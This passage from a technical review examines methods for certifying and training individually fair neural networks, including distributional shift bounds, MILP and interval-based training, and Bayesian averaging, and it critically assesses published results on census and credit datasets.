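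Each of these maxima is over a single number, so a grid can bound it rigorously. Because gᵢ never decreases, its value between neighbouring grid points a and b is at most gᵢ(b), and the penalty is at least λaᵖ. In the example, a grid with steps of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.495, and steps of 0.01 give 0.4545. If one fixes λ before drawing the sample, the bound is an average over independent people, so Hoeffding's inequality can also bound the sampling error.

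The formula is well known, and SenSR already uses it for training. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, proved that, under mild conditions, the best λ gives exactly the worst average over all populations within the budget. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) restates the theorem and emphasizes that it reduces an infinite-dimensional problem to a search over one number.

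Gao and Kleywegt's analysis also reveals a smaller gap in the 2023 method. The worst population may split one observed person's weight between two positions, whereas Wicker and colleagues move each person's full weight to a single position. Suppose there is only one observed person, with the g from the example and γ = 1. Moving the full weight by 1 gives 0.30. Moving half the weight by 2 uses the same budget and gives 0.45. This contradicts an argument in the paper's appendix that moves of full weights cover every population within the budget. The practical effect is small because at most one person's weight has to be split, so the error is at most 1/n. The bound with λ also covers split weights.

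### How tight the bounds were

Wicker and colleagues tested their bounds on Folktables, a collection of US census data from 2015 to 2021. Its tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (Income), has a job (Employ) or has health insurance (Coverage). They trained networks on data from California and considered how they would fare in other states. To choose γ, they computed the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states and took the upper quartile, so a quarter of the pairs are farther apart than γ. This value was about 0.15 for Employ and 0.4 for Coverage.

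They then averaged the individual certificates over the people in each of the other states. The lower bound for the worst population came close to the highest of these averages. The upper bound was above it, and the two were closest for networks trained to keep the distributional violation small. The results for shifts between years were similar, although the years differed less than the states did. These comparisons are a weak test of the upper bound, because it has to hold for every population within the budget and the census recorded only a few of them. The state averages also use interval certificates, so the actual violations may be smaller.

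The upper bound becomes much looser as the budget grows. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grew to almost an order of magnitude as γ increased from 0.01 to 0.2. Wider networks also had higher upper bounds. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the error that accumulates during interval propagation and caution that the wider networks are not necessarily less fair.

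The box also loosens the bound, especially when there are many features. Even a box aligned with the ellipsoid's axes then contains mostly people who do not count as similar. The ellipsoid fills 79% of such a box in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten and about one part in 40 million in twenty. The bound loosens less than these volumes suggest. If the region is a ball and the score is linear, the box overstates the largest possible change by a factor of at most √d in d dimensions, or about 4.5 in twenty.

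## Training for a certificate and judging the result

A network trained only for accuracy usually gets a vacuous bound, for two reasons. It may depend heavily on proxies for the sensitive feature, so its true fairness violation is large. The bound may also be far above the true violation, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the two close.

Suppose each of the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer can vary by 0.1 either way and has an output weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Under interval propagation, the logit can then vary by 256 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.56 either way. If the logit starts at zero, the score can range from 0.072 to 0.928, so the certificate is 0.856. The score may actually change very little, because the real neurons do not vary independently. Training that penalises the bound can reduce both the network's dependence on proxies and how far the bound overstates the change in the score.

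### What each method penalises

Fairness through unawareness, the method used in the 2022 certification experiments, removes the sensitive features and adds no penalty term, so it is as fast as ordinary training.

SenSR uses a gradient search to move each training example, mainly along the sensitive directions, to a point where the network predicts the label badly. It then trains the network on the moved examples. This adds little time but gives no guarantee.

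Benussi and colleagues find the worst case with a mixed-integer program instead. For each training example x with label y, they minimise

λL(f(x), y) + (1 − λ)|f(x) − f(x*)|.

L is the ordinary prediction loss, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and x* is the person similar to x whom the network treats most differently. To find x*, the solver fixes the input to one copy of the network at x and varies the input to the other. The algorithm then runs the real network on x* and updates the weights with a gradient step. Because the weights have changed, it must build and solve new programs for the next batch. Benussi and colleagues use λ = 1, which is ordinary training, for the first half of training and λ = 0.5 for the second.

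The penalty covers only people similar to the training examples and is traded off against the accuracy term, so the certificate comes from a separate all-pairs calculation on the trained network. Benussi and colleagues write that their method is "guaranteed to outperform SenSR" up to the ε used in training. It outperformed SenSR in their experiments, but the algorithm does not guarantee that result.

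Wicker and colleagues offer three cheaper losses. Each adds a weighted fairness term to L:

- F-IBP adds the average interval certificate of the training examples, without any shift in the population.
- L-DIF adds the lower bound on the violation for the worst population within the shift budget.
- U-DIF adds the upper bound for that population.

U-DIF penalises the certified quantity, which can be hard to reduce early in training. When an interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1, both its ends lie on flat parts of the sigmoid, so small changes to the weights barely affect its width. Wicker and colleagues propose L-DIF as a compromise because the lower bound may be easier to optimise.

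### Results for all pairs

Benussi and colleagues compared the first three methods using the Mahalanobis metric and ε = 0.2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Dataset | Training | Certified bound | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Unawareness | 0.848 | 0.831 | 0.718 |
| Adult | SenSR | 0.063 | 0.694 | 0.743 |
| Adult | MILP | 0.006 | 0.715 | 0.761 |
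| Credit | Unawareness | 0.230 | 0.817 | 0.648 |
| Credit | SenSR | 0.024 | 0.743 | 0.687 |
| Credit | MILP | 0.008 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| German | Unawareness | 0.090 | 0.751 | 0.623 |
| German | SenSR | 0.107 | 0.705 | 0.719 |
| German | MILP | 0.002 | 0.685 | 0.719 |

Always predicting the larger class would give an accuracy of about 0.76 on Adult, 0.78 on Credit and 0.70 on German. The MILP networks do no better than this on any dataset. They do distinguish between the classes, though, since their balanced accuracy is above the 0.5 that a constant prediction would get.

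On Adult, the unaware networks recognised about 50% of the high earners and 94% of everyone else, as calculated from the two accuracy figures and the class sizes. The MILP networks recognised about 85% and 67%. Benussi and colleagues suggest that fair training counteracts the class imbalance. But lowering the cutoff of an ordinary network would also identify more high earners and misclassify more of the others, so the higher balanced accuracy doesn't show that fair training improved the predictions.

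For networks with more than one hidden layer, Benussi and colleagues report that MILP training improved the bound by an average factor of 78,598 over unawareness and 27,739 over SenSR. The Adult figures in the table give factors of only about 140 and 10. A single denominator close to zero can make an average of ratios enormous. If two unaware networks both have a bound of 0.8, and MILP training reduces one to 0.008 and the other to 0.000005, the factors are 100 and 160,000, and their average is about 80,000, though the difference between the two new bounds would hardly matter to any applicant. For outputs between 0 and 1, an average factor of 78,598 requires at least one bound below 0.000013, which is close to the solver's precision of 0.00001.

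The bounds also vary between training runs. For networks with one hidden layer of eight neurons on Credit, the MILP bounds had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. Since no bound is negative, at least one of the five must have exceeded 0.2, far above the 0.008 in the table.

MILP training took 121 minutes for a single layer of eight neurons on Adult and 710 minutes for two layers of 16 on Credit. On the Credit network, unawareness took 30 seconds and SenSR took nine seconds. The 100-neuron network that took nine hours to train on Adult had a bound of 0.0007, compared with 0.042 with SenSR. Benussi and colleagues argue that a sensitive application may justify the extra training time, which the developer spends only once, and that solving the optimization problems in parallel would reduce it.

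An "epoch" in these experiments was probably a single batch rather than the usual full pass through the training data, so full passes might take much longer than these times suggest. The paper lists 400 epochs for Adult, which has about 36,000 training examples. If each epoch were a full pass, the second half of the training would require solving more than seven million mixed-integer programs in 121 minutes, or about 1,000 per second, which is implausible.

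### Results for populations

Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on the three census tasks. In the table below, the third-to-last column gives the average certificate for people in the test data. The last two columns give the highest such average among the shifted populations in the census and the upper bound for every population within the shift budget.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | No shift | Observed shifts | All shifts in budget |
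|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unawareness | 0.820 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Income | SenSR | 0.782 | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| Income | F-IBP | 0.771 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.130 |
| Income | L-DIF | 0.763 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Income | U-DIF | 0.725 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| Employ | Unawareness | 0.809 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.999 |
| Employ | SenSR | 0.743 | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.639 |
| Employ | F-IBP | 0.743 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.178 |
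| Employ | L-DIF | 0.738 | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Employ | U-DIF | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.067 |
| Coverage | Unawareness | 0.721 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coverage | SenSR | 0.709 | 0.538 | 0.865 | 0.899 |
| Coverage | F-IBP | 0.699 | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.288 |
| Coverage | L-DIF | 0.698 | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| Coverage | U-DIF | 0.681 | 0.000 | 0.042 | 0.071 |

Penalising a bound made the biggest difference. On Employ, F-IBP matched SenSR's accuracy and reduced the last figure from 0.639 to 0.178. Stricter losses brought smaller improvements and lowered accuracy more. On Income, moving from L-DIF to U-DIF lowered the bound by another 0.053 but reduced accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

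The fairness columns contain only upper bounds, whose validity depends on the box and the search discussed above. Without lower bounds, the columns don't show how much of the improvement comes from fairer treatment and how much from networks that are easier to certify. SenSR may look worse than it is, because its training does not use the interval bound that the comparison uses.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced these census tasks, provides a baseline for judging the accuracies. Across the United States in 2018, predicting the same class for everyone would have been right 63.1% of the time for income, 56.7% for employment and 70.2% for public health coverage. The U-DIF networks are well above the baselines for income and employment but below the one for public health coverage, as are the F-IBP and L-DIF networks. The comparison is only approximate because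 class sizes vary between states and years.

Training was much faster than with MILP. On a laptop, F-IBP took less than five minutes for networks with more than 4,000 neurons, and L-DIF, the slowest of the three methods, took less than an hour for one with 4,096.

### Checks before trusting a low bound

A network can achieve a low bound by treating everybody equally badly. Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) describes a college admissions system that rejects every applicant. It treats similar people alike, but applicants who could succeed at college can rightly complain. In a second case, the developers of a system that predicts reoffending raise everybody's risk score by the same amount for no reason. The differences between the scores stay the same, so a certificate would not detect the change. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness,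 and recommends combining it with other criteria, including group measures.

Fleisher also notes a drawback of making a model insensitive to protected features, as SenSR does. A university may want to treat a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because the test is biased or because the Black applicant had less access to preparation. A model that must ignore race cannot make this adjustment.

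Group measures can improve or worsen when a bound falls. On Income, Wicker and colleagues found that U-DIF reduced the demographic parity gap, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, from 0.074 with ordinary training to 0.000. But the equalised odds gap, which compares error rates between men and women, rose from 0.027 to 0.094. The network therefore does not give everybody the same decision, which would make both gaps zero.

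The two gaps can move in opposite directions when the groups have different shares of high earners. Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women are high earners, and the model correctly identifies 300 high earners in each group. The rates of positive predictions are equal, but the model finds 75% of the high-earning men and 100% of the high-earning women.

In the 2022 experiments, MILP training reduced the equalised odds gap on all three classification datasets, but only from 0.663 to 0.600 on Adult. Such results may not hold in other places. Ding and colleagues found that gaps between groups could widen or narrow when they trained a model on data from one state and tested it on data from another.

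Shrinking the scores can also produce a low bound. In an example constructed for this reference, the bank's model σ(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1) has a worst difference of 0.173 between similar people. Dividing its logits by 100 reduces this to 0.002. But no logit changes sign, so every decision at the threshold of 0.5 stays the same, and the worst pair, (0.325, 0) and (0.425, 1), still get opposite decisions.

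Comparing the worst difference with the full range of scores shows that the division does little to make the network fairer. The original scores run from 0.269 to 0.818, and the worst difference is 32% of that range. After the division, all scores lie between 0.497 and 0.504, and the worst difference is still 28% of the range.

A global certificate limits the range of scores. Any two people can be joined by a straight line of imaginary people, each within ε of the next. If the certificate covers them all, each step changes the score by at most δ. With Adult's 40 features scaled between 0 and 1, no two people are more than √40 ≈ 6.3 apart, which is 32 steps of 0.2. A bound of 0.006 would then confine all scores to a band at most about 0.19 wide. That figure may not hold, because the imaginary people can have fractional values for yes-or-no features such as occupation, which the solver may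 have excluded, and the features may have had a wider scale. The published tables don't include the range of scores, so they don't show whether MILP or U-DIF training shrank it.

### Guaranteeing equal decisions

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, checked decisions directly by changing only the sensitive feature of each person in the test data and recording whether the decision stayed the same. On the German credit data, with age as the sensitive feature, the decision stayed the same for 88.5% of people with ordinary training, 83.5% with MILP training and 100% with U-DIF. On a dataset about passing the bar exam, with gender as the sensitive feature, U-DIF reached 90.36%. Zhang and Sun suggest that MILP training does worse on this test because it limits differences in scores rather than changes in decisions. They ran both methods on networks with five hidden layers, so the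 results may differ from those of the original networks.

Their own method aims to guarantee that changing the sensitive feature never changes the decision for any input. It starts with a network whose weights are random and close to zero. The verifier Fairify proved all six starting networks fair, taking 38.1 minutes for the census income network. During training, the algorithm randomly replaces some people's sensitive feature with another value. It sets the replacement rate so that updates that could make the network depend on this feature cancel out on average.

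The resulting networks passed the test for every person in all six datasets, and were on average about 0.8% less accurate than ordinarily trained networks. On census income data, 100 epochs of training took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training. LCIFR, an earlier method that certifies fairness around individual people, took 497 seconds.

The proof is weaker than these results suggest. Under the central theorem, a network is only "expected" to remain fair after an update, but the paper concludes that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair. This does not follow, because a change that averages zero can still affect fairness. If an update changes a weight by +0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability, the weight always moves, and even a tiny dependence on the sensitive feature can change decisions near the threshold. Running Fairify on the finished networks could settle whether they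 are fair, but Zhang and Sun report proofs only for the starting ones.

Deleting the sensitive feature gives the same guarantee with no special training, but Zhang and Sun leave this option out of their comparison. Neither deletion nor special training limits the use of proxies for that feature.

### Averaging over many networks

In *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Doherty, Wicker and colleagues studied whether Bayesian training makes networks fairer without a fairness penalty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, and it averages predictions over many draws from that distribution. Averaging can cancel differences in how the network treats similar people. If one draw scores two similar people 0.9 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.5 and 0.6, their average scores are 0.7 and 0.6, a gap of only 0.1.

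Doherty and colleagues adapted two gradient attacks to fairness metrics, searched around randomly chosen people and recorded the largest difference they found. On Adult and Folktables, Bayesian networks usually had smaller differences than ordinary ones, most consistently when their weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relatively accurate method. With this method, using 50 draws of the weights instead of one cut the measured bias by about half. Averaging several separately trained ordinary networks hardly helped, so biases cancelling out in the average do not alone explain the result.

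These figures are estimates from a search, not certificates. Doherty and colleagues suggest that Bayesian averaging reduces the size of the gradients, which would make scores less sensitive to changes in the input. But the attacks follow those same gradients, so they may miss more bad cases when the gradients are small. Part of the apparent gain in fairness could therefore come from a weaker search. Checking this would require upper bounds for the same networks.
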